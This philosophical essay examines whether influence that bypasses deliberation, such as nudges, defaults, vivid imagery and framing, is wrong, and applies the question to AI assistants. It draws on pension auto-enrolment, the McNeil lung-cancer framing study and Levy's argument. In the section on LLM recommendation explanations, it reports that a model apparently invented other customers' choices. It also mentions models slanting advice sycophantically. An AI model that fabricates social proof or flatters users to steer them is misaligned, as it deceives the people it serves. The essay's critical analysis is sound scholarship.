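# Whether an AI may ever influence people in ways that bypass their deliberation

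## What it means to influence someone without engaging their reasoning

People change their minds in response to reasons, but also in response to a tone of voice, a striking picture or the order in which someone lists the options. Moral philosophers have long argued about when one person may use such means on another, usually discussing advertisements, doctors' advice and government health campaigns. Conversational AI has added a case with unusual reach. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) notes that ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users by 2026. The dispute is over whether an AI may ever influence people in ways that bypass their own thinking and, if so, on what terms.

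When a smoker asks an AI assistant whether to quit, several kinds of reply might get them to do it. The assistant could give statistics. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) records a reply from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet saying that two prescription drugs, varenicline and bupropion, roughly double quit rates. The assistant could instead describe a diseased lung in detail. It could keep the facts short and the tone warm, so that quitting feels less frightening. Or it could offer a finished plan, with next Monday already entered as the first day without cigarettes, for the smoker to keep or change.

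### Between argument and force

The statistics are an attempt at rational persuasion, which is influence by evidence and argument that the person can examine and reject. If the smoker learned that the drug trials were unsound, the figure would no longer be persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats this as the distinguishing feature of rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny.

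*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. An assistant would do this if it controlled the smoker's health insurance and threatened to cancel it. Deception creates a false belief. An assistant that invented a shadow on the smoker's chest X-ray would deceive the smoker but still engage their reasoning, since quitting at once is a sensible conclusion from that premise.

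The lung, the warm tone and the ready-made plan fit none of these descriptions. They remove no option and need not contain a falsehood, but they influence people by more than the evidence they supply. Bioethicists used to call everything between argument and coercion "manipulation". Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objected that this usage covers a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture and a husband who cheers up his partner with flattering remarks. In ordinary speech the word is an accusation, and most writers reserve it for influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion and is widely considered at least partly wrong. They still disagree about what makes it wrong. For AI systems, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ties manipulation to the influenced person's lack of full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that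 harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence.

Deliberation is the conscious weighing of reasons for and against a belief or an action. "Subrational influence" is a neutral term for influence on belief or choice that works through other processes. It includes the husband's flattery, which few people would object to.

One form of this influence is the nudge, a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices without removing any option or making one much harder or more expensive to choose than another. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the term famous in 2008, and philosophers have argued over nudges ever since. The plan with Monday filled in is a nudge because the smoker can easily delete the date.

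Processing fluency, or how easy a statement feels to read or understand, affects how true the statement seems. Other features of style may have a similar effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) examines the level of detail and confidence in AI replies, and warns that people are often unaware of such influence.

Associative priming is exposure to a word or image that activates related ideas and supposedly alters later judgment or behaviour. In its most famous demonstration, which the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues published in 1996, people walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. Replication Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026) calls the evidence for this kind of unconscious influence "surprisingly weak", so an assistant that scattered words about fresh air through its replies might not influence its users at all.

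### Fast and slow processes

Much of this vocabulary is based on the idea that the mind runs two kinds of process. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Type 1 processes as fast, automatic and opaque to consciousness. For example, the smoker winces at the lung before forming any thought about it. Type 2 processes are slow and reflective, as when the smoker compares patches with tablets, checks the cost and recalls what went wrong last time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman's labels, System 1 and System 2, are better known.

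Psychologists dispute how sharply automatic thinking can be divided from deliberation. Speed, automaticity and lack of awareness do not always occur together, and some researchers prefer to describe a continuum. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine argues that both defenders and critics of nudges have a mistaken view of the mind. The definition of subrational influence holds either way, because it only separates conscious weighing from everything else. But automatic processes are not necessarily irrational, since they also let people catch a friend's sarcasm or notice a smell of gas.

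### Bypassing reasoning, impairing it and lending it a shortcut

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, gives a working list of the rational capacities: the abilities to revise one's beliefs in line with basic logic, judge options against one's own beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values to new information, and act on the resulting judgment. Strictly speaking, an influence bypasses these capacities when they play no part in what the person does. Gorin's example, borrowed from the philosopher Alfred Mele, is a dean who hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into being more industrious. Subliminal advertising would be another example if it worked as people imagine.

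Hardly anything an assistant could do to a smoker would bypass reasoning in the strict sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that sense is so narrow that guilt trips and nagging would not count as manipulation either. In a looser and more useful sense, an influence bypasses reasoning when the person does not consciously reason about it on that occasion, even though they remain able to. For example, a smoker might leave the start date set to Monday without ever thinking about it.

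Impairing deliberation differs from bypassing it because the person still deliberates, but less well. Gorin imagines officials who use a compliant press to frighten the public before introducing a security bill. The frightened citizens give safety too much weight and fail to assess the bill's other effects. A description of lung disease could impair a smoker's deliberation in the same way if it made them too panicked to compare treatments.

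An influence can also stand in for reasoning that is not working. Gorin describes a severely depressed patient who cannot bring herself to make a decision that fits her own considered judgments. Her doctor words the choice so that a known bias leads her to make it, and the wording acts as a kind of proxy for the capacities that depression has weakened. The Monday date might similarly help a smoker who decided months ago to quit but loses heart every evening.

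So the same technique can bypass one smoker's reasoning but help another act on theirs. An assistant can't tell which has happened from the technique alone, and it often knows too little about the person to judge. The distinction is also open to abuse, because almost anyone trying to influence a person can describe the push as a shortcut to what that person "really" thinks.

### The argument from respect

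The basic case against subrational influence does not depend on bad results. It runs as follows:

1. Respect for persons requires that anyone who tries to change what they believe or do address them as reasoners, by offering considerations they can weigh.
2. Subrational influence changes belief or choice without addressing the person as a reasoner.
3. So subrational influence fails to show the person the respect that is due.
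4. Failing to show a person due respect is pro tanto wrong: wrong in one respect, so that it needs a justification, though other reasons may outweigh it.
5. Therefore subrational influence is pro tanto wrong.

The first premise has Kantian roots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Thomas Hill, who finds in Kant's duty of respect the idea that we should reason with others rather than influence them by nonrational techniques. It also cites Claudia Mills, who holds that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one. The argument explains why a smoker who quits, and is healthier for it, may still resent finding out how the assistant brought it about, a reaction that consequences alone don't explain. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, similarly argues that a system with a desirable goal still raises ethical problems if its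 process bypasses reasoning or consent. Writers on the subject therefore need to distinguish process harm, which lies in how someone is influenced, from outcome harm, which is the damage that follows.

Critics of the first premise say that it demands too much. If respecting people means appealing only to their dispassionate reasoning, then it rules out appeals to the Golden Rule, which invite people to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end, and few would accept that. People also may not be the kind of reasoners the premise assumes. Cholbi (2020), in *Equal Respect for Rational Agency*, observes that findings about bias may seem troubling to Kantians, who hold that we owe rational agents more or less equal respect.

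Sarah Buss disputes the claim that such influence undermines autonomy, the capacity to run one's own life. She argues that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that a self-governing person would not want to be rid of manipulation altogether, since falling in love involves a good deal of it. Blumenthal-Barby accepts part of this but denies that it applies to medicine. She may not mind if her husband's charisma gets her to take out the garbage, but she may well mind if her physician's gets her to take a drug. An AI assistant that answers health questions seems more like the physician.

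The vivid image best shows why the second premise is also open to doubt. Many smokers know the risks but have never taken them in, and a picture might help them appreciate a reason they already have. Blumenthal-Barby describes two doctors who show a patient the same graphic video about the consequences of refusing surgery. One thinks the video is the best way to make those consequences real, while the other thinks the patient is an idiot who could not follow an explanation. She says only the second doctor does something ethically problematic, because the patient senses the contempt and the relationship suffers. She is similarly tolerant of graphic warnings on cigarette packets because the health agency has a duty to reduce smoking, tobacco advertisers were already using nonargumentative means, and most people would probably endorse the pictures or at least not repudiate them. She admits that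 the last claim is her intuition, and she wants evidence on how the public sees such campaigns.

If she is right, some vivid images do address people as reasoners. It is less clear how the test applies to an AI assistant. A patient can sometimes read a doctor's attitude in person. A smoker reading a chatbot's description of a lung can go by the chatbot's manner, but the purposes of the company behind it are much harder to check.

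### No reply without wording, order and tone

Applying the argument from respect raises a further difficulty. Every reply has a length, a first sentence and a tone, and any of these may influence the reader without engaging their reasoning. If all such influence is pro tanto wrong, then answering a question at all seems to be pro tanto wrong too.

Yousefi and colleagues found in their audit that ordinary replies can differ widely. They put four questions about quitting smoking to six widely used models, writing as twelve different people, and collected 2,880 answers, half of them under a special instruction. Without the instruction, Google's two Gemini models averaged about 1,120 words and Anthropic's two Claude models about 195. Gemini 2.5 Flash sent the user to a doctor or some other authority in half of its replies, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs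 in 22 percent of replies to supposed teenagers and 88 percent of replies to people of 40 or 68, a gap that is partly defensible because the drugs lack approval for minors. The audit did not measure effects on readers, so it cannot show that any of these differences changed a smoker's mind. But it is hard to identify a neutral reply from these figures.

Yousefi and colleagues recommend a "factual floor", a set of core facts that every user should get where the same clinical guidance applies. They summarize this as "Vary the wrapping, not the contents". This is sensible in medicine, and it puts the reasons in front of people, which matters to the argument from respect. But most subrational influence happens through the wrapping, which the floor does not restrict.

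Even a conversation built around a smoker's own deliberation has to be shaped in ways that aren't arguments. Motivational interviewing is a counselling method in which the client, rather than the counsellor, comes up with the reasons to change. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot built on this method and tested on 106 smokers. The chatbot was instructed to begin with small talk, keep each turn short, and avoid discussing plans until the smoker gave fewer reasons to keep smoking. A week later, participants' confidence that they could quit had risen by 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. However, there was no comparison group, and the researchers had picked mostly people with low confidence, so some of the rise may be scores drifting back towards the average.

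The evidence in a reply and the manner of its delivery can also have opposite effects on a person's decision. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment with 1,500 participants in which the model slanted its advice towards what each person was already inclined to do. The paper adds that a flattering reply can still improve the final choice if it raises enough considerations the person had neglected.

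Even if some influence is unavoidable, that does not excuse every way of influencing people. Some defenders of nudges argue that nobody can be blamed for choosing something unavoidable. A cafeteria, for example, has to put something at eye level, so it may as well be the fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of Jones, who cannot help bumping into people in a crowded subway car on the way to a job interview. The inevitable bumping does not excuse Jones when he uses the crush to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

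The story is a counterexample to the inference, but it proves less than it may appear to. Jones's bump is wrong largely because it makes the rival lose the interview. A passenger who has to lean on someone, and does so in a way that stops a stranger from falling, seems to do nothing wrong. The comparison does show that unavoidable and chosen influence need separate treatment. An assistant must have some tone, but it need not be the one that produced the most quit attempts in testing. A developer who learns that a tone has this effect and keeps it for that reason has also chosen it.

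This suggests a narrower second premise, limited to influence that someone selects or knowingly keeps for its effect on belief or choice. Under that premise, nobody does wrong merely by speaking in a tone. But the argument no longer covers influence that no one intended or looked for, which may be a large share of the influence AI systems exert.

Manipulative influence is only pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, but other reasons can outweigh that one. Suppose a woman has left an abusive partner and is tempted to return, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to keep her away. Most people would not condemn the friend on balance, though many would say it would have been better to find another way. On a weaker view, such influence is wrong only prima facie, meaning that there is a presumption against it which some situations cancel altogether, as when a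 player misdirects an opponent in a ball game and has nothing to regret.

If choosing a tone for its effect on smokers is pro tanto wrong, a developer always has a reason to look for a plainer reply that works as well, and to switch to it if one is found. If the presumption against such influence lapses when the goal is health, the developer has no such reason. Tobacco is the leading preventable cause of death, so the warm tone might be justified on either view. Using the same tone to sell the smoker a phone would be much harder to justify.

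## Automatic enrolment in pensions: the standard case for nudging

The best-known nudge is automatic enrolment in workplace pensions. Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account that takes a share of each pay cheque and to which the employer often adds money. Under an opt-in plan, new employees save nothing in it unless they sign up. Under automatic enrolment, they join the plan unless they opt out, with a contribution rate and fund that the employer has picked.

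*The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied a large US company that switched to automatic enrolment. Initial enrolment rose from 49 percent to 86 percent, as summarised in *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003). Many of the new savers kept the default contribution rate of 3 percent of pay and the default fund, which was low-risk and low-return. Few earlier employees had chosen that combination. The nudge could therefore leave an employee who would otherwise have signed up for 6 percent with a smaller pension.

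Governments have since adopted the idea widely. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) lists six countries with national schemes, including Britain, Italy and New Zealand. American law now requires automatic enrolment in most 401(k) plans set up since the end of 2022.

### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually give three explanations for why people stay enrolled by default. The simplest is inertia, because opting out takes time and effort and people put it off. Another is implied endorsement. Employees assume that someone chose the default for a good reason, and Madrian and Shea concluded that some of them took it as investment advice. The third is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Once enrolled, people think of the pension as theirs, so leaving the plan feels like a loss.

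These mechanisms raise different moral questions. An employee who thinks "the company probably looked into this" is treating the default as evidence, and may be doing so consciously. Framing also raises the question of whether such a signal amounts to a reason. Inertia is harder to describe as a response to evidence, since it would keep people in a bad plan about as well as in a good one.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) examined which mechanisms matter most. Two trained coders rated existing experiments on how strongly each design was likely to trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like a recommendation or like the status quo. The effort of opting out made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence against inertia because few of the experiments varied that effort. Governments do vary it. For example,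 Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

### The case for steering people

Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. It is paternalist because the planner steers people towards what is good for them, and libertarian because they remain free to choose otherwise.

Thaler and Sunstein first argue that an employer must set some rule for people who do nothing, and that a contribution of zero is only one option. The employer could instead require everyone to choose, which raises enrolment above the opt-in level but by less than automatic enrolment does. They reply that this is also a rule, and that it forces a decision on people who would rather not make one.

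An influence is not excused just because it is unavoidable, as the case of Jones in the subway showed, so Thaler and Sunstein must also claim that the default is good for employees. In 2003 they wanted to measure this "as objectively as possible", and they pointed out that people often choose worse than they would with full information and perfect willpower. *Market nudges and autonomy* (Ivanković and Engelen, 2022) reports that by their 2008 book *Nudge*, the standard was that people should be better off in their own judgement. The change matters for the argument from respect because only the objective standard lets an employer overrule an employee who has thought carefully about saving and decided against it.

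There is some evidence that automatic enrolment meets the later standard. In companies that match contributions, most employees under opt-in plans join eventually, and few of those who are automatically enrolled leave. A study Thaler worked on showed employees the projected retirement incomes from three unlabelled portfolios: their own, the average among their colleagues and the median. Only 20 percent preferred their own to the median. If people care so little for the portfolios they picked, they may lose little when a default picks for them.

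The low opt-out rate is the weakest part of this evidence, because inertia would produce a low rate even in a plan that people disliked. Employees who join an opt-in plan late are better evidence, since they had to overcome inertia to do it. Thaler and Sunstein recognize a related problem: if choices depend on the starting point, a planner can't select the starting point by looking at what people choose. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003), a longer defence, says that preferences are often "ill-formed". That weakens the complaint that a default overrides what employees want, but it also makes the standard "better off by their own lights" harder to apply.

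Save More Tomorrow, a scheme Thaler designed with the economist Shlomo Benartzi, avoids much of this difficulty by asking employees to agree in advance that their contributions will go up with every pay rise. At the first company to try it, those who joined increased their saving from 3.5 percent of their pay to 11.6 percent in a little over two years. They were volunteers, so they may have been unusually keen to save. But unlike automatically enrolled employees, they had agreed to a scheme that relies on their inertia.

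### Control over one's own evaluation

The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch objected in 2010 that leaving the options open is not enough. They say that nudging reduces people's "control over their own evaluations and deliberations" (quoted in Ivanković and Engelen). They think nudges, especially covert ones, can threaten autonomy as much as coercion does. An employee whose employer fines non-savers at least knows about the pressure and can complain.

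Till Grüne-Yanoff, another philosopher, calls nudges manipulative because their designers deliberately use what they know about biases to get around people's reasoning. On this view, an opt-out form that a payroll clerk wrote without thinking about psychology is less objectionable than the same form written by a behavioural scientist. This fits the narrower version of the argument from respect, which applies only to influence chosen for its effect.

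Luc Bovens added two worries in 2009. One is that nudges tend to work best when people don't notice them. The other is that, over time, nudges may keep people from learning to decide for themselves. Someone whose employers have always arranged their pension may save enough but never learn to plan for old age, which leaves them badly placed when they first have to.

Yashar Saghai answered the objection about control in 2013 by narrowing the definition of a nudge. On his definition, an influence is a nudge only if it is easy to resist, so that the person can notice the pressure and restrain the inclination it produces without much effort. He argued that someone who can do this keeps substantial control even if they never resist. A clear letter and a one-page form probably meet this condition, but Chile's notarized statement probably does not.

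There is also evidence that employees can and do resist defaults. Some plans raise contributions automatically each year unless the employee objects. Choi and colleagues found that only 43 percent of employees at 21 firms accepted the increase on the first date, 36 percent on the second and 29 percent on the third. But these figures concern increases in saving, and employees are much less likely to opt out of enrolment itself. Saghai's condition also doesn't fully deal with procrastination. An employee who has meant to opt out for three years can notice the default and fill in the form, but it is debatable whether opting out is "easy" for them.

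The usual answer to Bovens's worry about unnoticed nudges is the publicity condition, which Thaler and Sunstein took from the political philosopher John Rawls. It forbids a government to adopt any policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. Automatic enrolment easily meets this condition, since ministers openly promote it. But Bovens wanted a stricter condition, under which a watchful person could spot each nudge as it happens. A minister's speech about pension policy does not help an employee who signs a contract without noticing the enrolment clause. Some AI companies' rules for their models include a disclosure test closer to what Bovens wanted.

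Sunstein has since moved some way towards the critics. His later work accepts that some nudges are manipulative, and his 2025 book *Manipulation* argues for a right not to be manipulated. The book treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, and argues that most nudges are not manipulative. A website that hides a subscription behind a ticked box tricks people, but an employer who openly explains the default does not. This is a good answer to critics who mainly object to secrecy, but it does less to answer Grüne-Yanoff, because an employer can announce a default and still rely on employees never getting round to changing it.

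### Telling people about the default

Experiments suggest that defaults still work when people are told about them. This matters for Sunstein's position, which would be hard to defend if employers lost the benefit of a default by being honest about it. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say, on a form with a default already selected. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand, and told others afterwards and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced both groups. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues reported a similar result in 2018 for donations to climate protection. Telling people about the default's likely influence, its purpose or both did not significantly weaken its effect.

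These results have two readings. Ivanković and Engelen use the philosopher John Christman's condition that a preference is autonomous only if the person would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to how it came about. People who learn about a default and stay with it seem to meet this condition, and perhaps they are glad of the suggestion. Alternatively, knowing about inertia may do little to reduce it, just as knowing about an optical illusion doesn't make the lines look equal. Disclosure would then make the influencer more honest without giving the employee much more control. The experiments cannot distinguish between these readings, because the default would still influence people after disclosure in either case.

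Felsen, Castelo and Reiner surveyed 2,775 Americans and Canadians for *Decisional enhancement and autonomy* (2013). Most had to imagine choosing between two job offers, one of them from an employer that ran a programme to improve its staff's decisions. Some respondents read about a covert version of the programme, such as a cafeteria that had moved the crisps and candy bars to a less convenient spot, and others about an overt one, such as a cafeteria that displayed the nutritional content of its food.

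Respondents preferred the overt version for decisions about eating, shopping, exercise and investing, but not for productivity at work. That analysis excluded everyone who had perceived the programme differently from how the researchers described it, including the half of those reading about a covert programme who thought it worked mainly through conscious thought. When Felsen and colleagues included these people, the difference for eating disappeared, leaving a preference for the overt version in three of the five scenarios. People who wanted help with a decision also liked both kinds of programme more. The survey therefore supports a modest preference for overt methods, but does not show that the public rejects covert ones.

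### How much a nudge achieves

If nudging is pro tanto wrong, its benefits have to justify it, so the size of its effect matters. Defaults appear to have a large effect. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets covering 73,675 people and found that switching from opt-in to opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the increase was about 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely, with ten datasets showing no significant effect and two showing lower uptake under opt-out.

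The figures for nudges in general are much more disputed. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of many kinds of nudge and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data to correct for publication bias, which arises when journals publish striking results more readily than dull ones, and their estimate was 0.04, with a range that included zero. They added that the studies differed so much that some nudges might still work well.

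Government trials avoid publication bias because researchers can obtain all the results, published or not. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared published academic trials with 126 trials run by two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for public agencies. The academic nudges raised uptake by 8.7 percentage points on average and the government ones by 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attributed a large part of the gap to selective publication.

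These lower estimates may not apply to defaults. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies, the results suggested that the missing ones had larger effects, although they warned that the check is unreliable when results vary so widely. The government trials also tested mostly reworded letters and emails, which are weaker tools than defaults. An average across all of these is therefore a poor guide to pensions in particular.

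A more serious problem for the pension case is that enrolling people does not necessarily make them richer in old age. Choi and colleagues studied employees at nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases or both. They compared 62,430 people who joined in the year after the change with 55,937 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year, as early studies did, suggests that the policies raised saving by 2.6 percent of income. The estimate fell to 0.6 percent when Choi and colleagues followed people for longer and counted their withdrawals.

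Much of the benefit disappears because employees who were not automatically enrolled start saving anyway and catch up. Some employees leave before they earn the right to keep the employer's contributions. When people change jobs, they cash out 42 percent of their account balances. Nine firms are a small sample, but the researchers cite larger data sets with the same effects.

This makes the nudge less valuable and arguably less intrusive. For many employees, the default mainly brings forward a decision they would have reached themselves. Some of those who cash out may have needed the money all along, and Thaler and Sunstein conceded in 2003 that automatic enrolment could harm people who are short of cash. A gain of 0.6 percent of income might still justify a one-page form, but it would be too small to justify a method that seriously damaged people's control over their own lives.

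### Nudges in an AI's recommendations

A pension default is the same for every employee, but a language model can write a separate nudge for each person inside the explanation for its recommendation. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) tested this in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* with 529 people, about half of whom chose an instant coffee while the others chose a hotel in Vienna.

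Participants first listed and ranked the features they wanted, such as a dark roast or a pool. A program then offered each participant four products that matched those wishes equally well. Two had a sustainability feature, which was eco-friendly packaging for the coffees and an environmental certificate for the hotels. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for every product. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, each given different explanations of the greener products.

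| Group | What the explanation added | Share choosing a greener product |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing about sustainability | 51% |
| Plain disclosure | The name of the feature | 54% |
| Framing | The good that the feature does | 69% |
| Social norm | Other customers' choice of the product for that feature | 67% |

Framing and the social norm each made a significant difference to both coffee and hotel choices, but plain disclosure did not. Participants who saw the framing or the social norm also found the choice easier, and were as satisfied with it as the other participants. Halimeh and colleagues suggest that the wording helped people choose between equally good options. If so, it did little to override their preferences, and it might have much less effect on someone with a clear favourite.

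Each person made only one choice, and it was hypothetical. In all three groups that received sustainability information, the greener products also carried a visual badge, because a pilot study had found much weaker effects from text alone. The badge can't explain the differences between those three groups, but a chatbot that used only text might have a weaker effect.

The design used by Halimeh and colleagues does not quite establish their conclusion that presentation changed behaviour and information did not. For plain disclosure, they instructed the model to name the feature without explaining it, so a participant might read that a hotel had "Green Key certification" without learning what that meant. The framed version said that the certificate meant the hotel was reducing environmental harm. That is information to someone who had never heard of Green Key, and choosing the hotel because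 of it is a response to a reason. The similar result for coffee suggests that missing information does not fully explain the effect, since most people already know what recyclable packaging is.

The social norm has a different problem, which is that the model may have made it up. In one explanation, the model wrote that customers looking at similar coffees had "widely chosen" the product for its recyclable packaging. But its instructions supplied only the participant's preferences and the product's attributes, with no sales figures, and the coffees appeared under invented brand names. The researchers checked the environmental claims and found that the products' data supported 99 percent of them, but this check did not cover claims about other customers. If the model made up those customers' behaviour, this was deception, and we can learn little about honest nudging from the 67 percent figure.

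Participants did not know that the explanations were meant to steer them, and the researchers avoided mentioning sustainability until after the choice. They recommend that companies disclose the purpose of such explanations. They expect the effect to persist after disclosure but leave testing this to future work.

It is also harder to say that these nudges made people better off by their own standards. A pension benefits the person who saves, whereas recyclable packaging mostly benefits other people. A shopper who cares about the environment might welcome the reminder. But the effect remained after Halimeh and colleagues adjusted for participants' environmental values, and they take this as a sign that the nudges also influenced people who weren't already inclined to choose green products. That would make the method more useful for environmental policy, but it wouldn't help shoppers who don't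 share that goal to pursue their own, so nudging them would have to be justified by the benefit to other people.

Most product recommendations come from companies with something to sell. Ivanković and Engelen argue that commercial nudges threaten autonomy more than government ones do, because no principle requires them to be mild, to serve people's interests as those people see them, or to be publicly justifiable. In their example, a magazine offered a web subscription for $59 and a print-and-web subscription for $125. When it added a print-only option, also at $125, the share of students choosing the bundle rose from 32 to 84 percent, although nobody had any reason to want the new option. The instructions that Halimeh and colleagues gave their model had a blank for the feature to promote. A retailer could fill it with a feature its most profitable products share.

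## A surgeon who says that 90 percent survive: whether framing bypasses reason at all

The framed hotel descriptions may have worked partly by explaining what an environmental certificate meant. To isolate the effect of framing, we need two descriptions that contain the same facts. A surgeon, for example, can say that 90 percent of patients survive an operation or that 10 percent die, and anyone who knows one figure can work out the other.

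In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many people out of 100 were still alive at each stage, and others read how many had died.

| Out of 100 people | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
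|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery is more dangerous than radiation at first, but of every 100 patients, it leaves 12 more alive after five years. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, report that 18 percent of the 247 people who saw survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44 percent of the 336 who saw mortality figures. Experienced physicians were as susceptible as patients. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report a smaller difference overall, with 75 percent choosing surgery in the survival version and 58 percent in the mortality version.

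Tversky worked on the original experiment, and he and Kahneman saw its result as a violation of invariance, the principle that a choice should not depend on how the options are described. Their explanation was that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further step from that point matters less to them. A rise from no deaths to 10 therefore feels bigger than a fall from 100 survivors to 90, so the main drawback of surgery looks worse in the mortality version, although it is the same in both.

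### A mistake in the arithmetic

Macchi and Zulato suspected that many readers had misunderstood the numbers. The 32 people who die within a year of surgery include the 10 who die during or just after it, but a reader may think they are 32 more. Adding up the deaths reported at each stage in this way gives 108 deaths per 100 surgery patients and 101 per 100 radiation patients.

They first repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found a larger effect than in the original. With survival figures, 81 percent chose surgery, compared with 20 percent with mortality figures. Students of medicine and statistics were affected too. Some participants noticed that the deaths added up to more than 100, which is impossible, but one of them still chose radiation because its total was lower.

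In a second experiment, with 180 students, the original wording again produced a large framing effect. The effect disappeared when Macchi and Zulato reworded the mortality version to say that 10 people die during surgery, 22 more within a year and 34 more within five years. They also slightly clarified the survival version.

If this explanation is right, much of the effect comes from a confusing sentence. A patient who rejects surgery because they think it kills more people in the long run is still reasoning, but from a false premise. However, the explanation doesn't cover a surgeon who says only that 90 percent survive, because that sentence gives the patient nothing to add up. If the wording still influences the patient, it must do so in some other way.

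### What a speaker's choice of words gives away

The patient may learn something from the surgeon's wording. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two frames are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker picked. Sher and McKenzie argue that framing effects are evidence of irrationality only when the frames are information equivalent.

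Everyday descriptions often fail that test. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it used to be fuller than if it started out empty, so a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably guess that someone has been drinking from it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar explanation for why people rate ground beef more highly when it is labeled "75% lean" than when it is labeled "25% fat". On this account, "75% lean" implies that ground beef usually contains more fat than this, which would be a good reason to prefer it. The traditional explanation is that "lean" has pleasant associations.

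"90 percent survive" may suggest that the operation's survival rate is higher than one might expect, and "10 percent die" may suggest that the operation is unusually dangerous. A patient who picks up on this infers something that neither sentence states, and whether it is true depends on why the surgeon chose those words.

### Levy's argument that nudges give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy draws a much broader conclusion in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). Levy argues that most nudges do not bypass reasoning. He defines a reason as a consideration for or against a belief or an action, and a reasoning mechanism as one whose function is to respond appropriately to reasons. Nothing in these definitions requires the mechanism to be slow or conscious. His argument runs roughly as follows:

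1. People usually present an option favourably, or make it the default, because they think it is a good one.
2. Those who respond to the frame or default treat it as an implicit recommendation.
3. A recommendation is a kind of testimony, and testimony from someone competent and well-meaning is evidence about what to do.
4. A mental process whose function is to respond to such evidence is a reasoning process, even if it is fast and unconscious.
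5. So a well-designed frame or default gives people a reason, and does not bypass their reasoning.

Levy supports the third step with an experiment on lung specialists. When researchers described a patient and asked whether to order a CT scan, 54 percent ordered one. When the description added that someone had already ordered the scan but it had not been done yet, only 29 percent cancelled it. The researchers attributed this to bias, since the patient's symptoms were the same in both versions. Levy answers that another doctor's decision is evidence about whether the patient needs a scan.

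Levy gives a similar answer to the finding that people rely more on defaults and frames when they are tired or distracted. Someone temporarily less able to judge for themselves has good reason to give more weight to other people's judgement, so this reliance need not be laziness. Conscious thought is not always more reliable, either. In his essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, he notes that people tend to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is true.

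If Levy is right, the second premise of the argument from respect is false for many nudges, because the surgeon who says that 90 percent survive is addressing the patient as a reasoner. The framing is still subrational influence, since the patient does not consciously weigh the surgeon's choice of words, but it would no longer be clear why respect requires addressing only conscious reasoning. Levy also claims that refusing to nudge can threaten autonomy, by withholding good reasons from people who would have responded to them.

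### Whether a cue is a reason

The lung cancer experiment fits this argument less well than it first appears. McNeil and colleagues framed both treatments the same way, so the survival version presented radiation as favourably as surgery. A surgeon who wanted to recommend surgery through framing would presumably tell the patient how many people survive surgery and how many die after radiation. Discussing a different example, Levy suggests that a frame can recommend which consideration deserves the most weight. The mortality version might then recommend paying attention to the risk of immediate death. That is possible, but this recommendation is much vaguer than "have the operation", and Tversky and Kahneman can explain the result without it.

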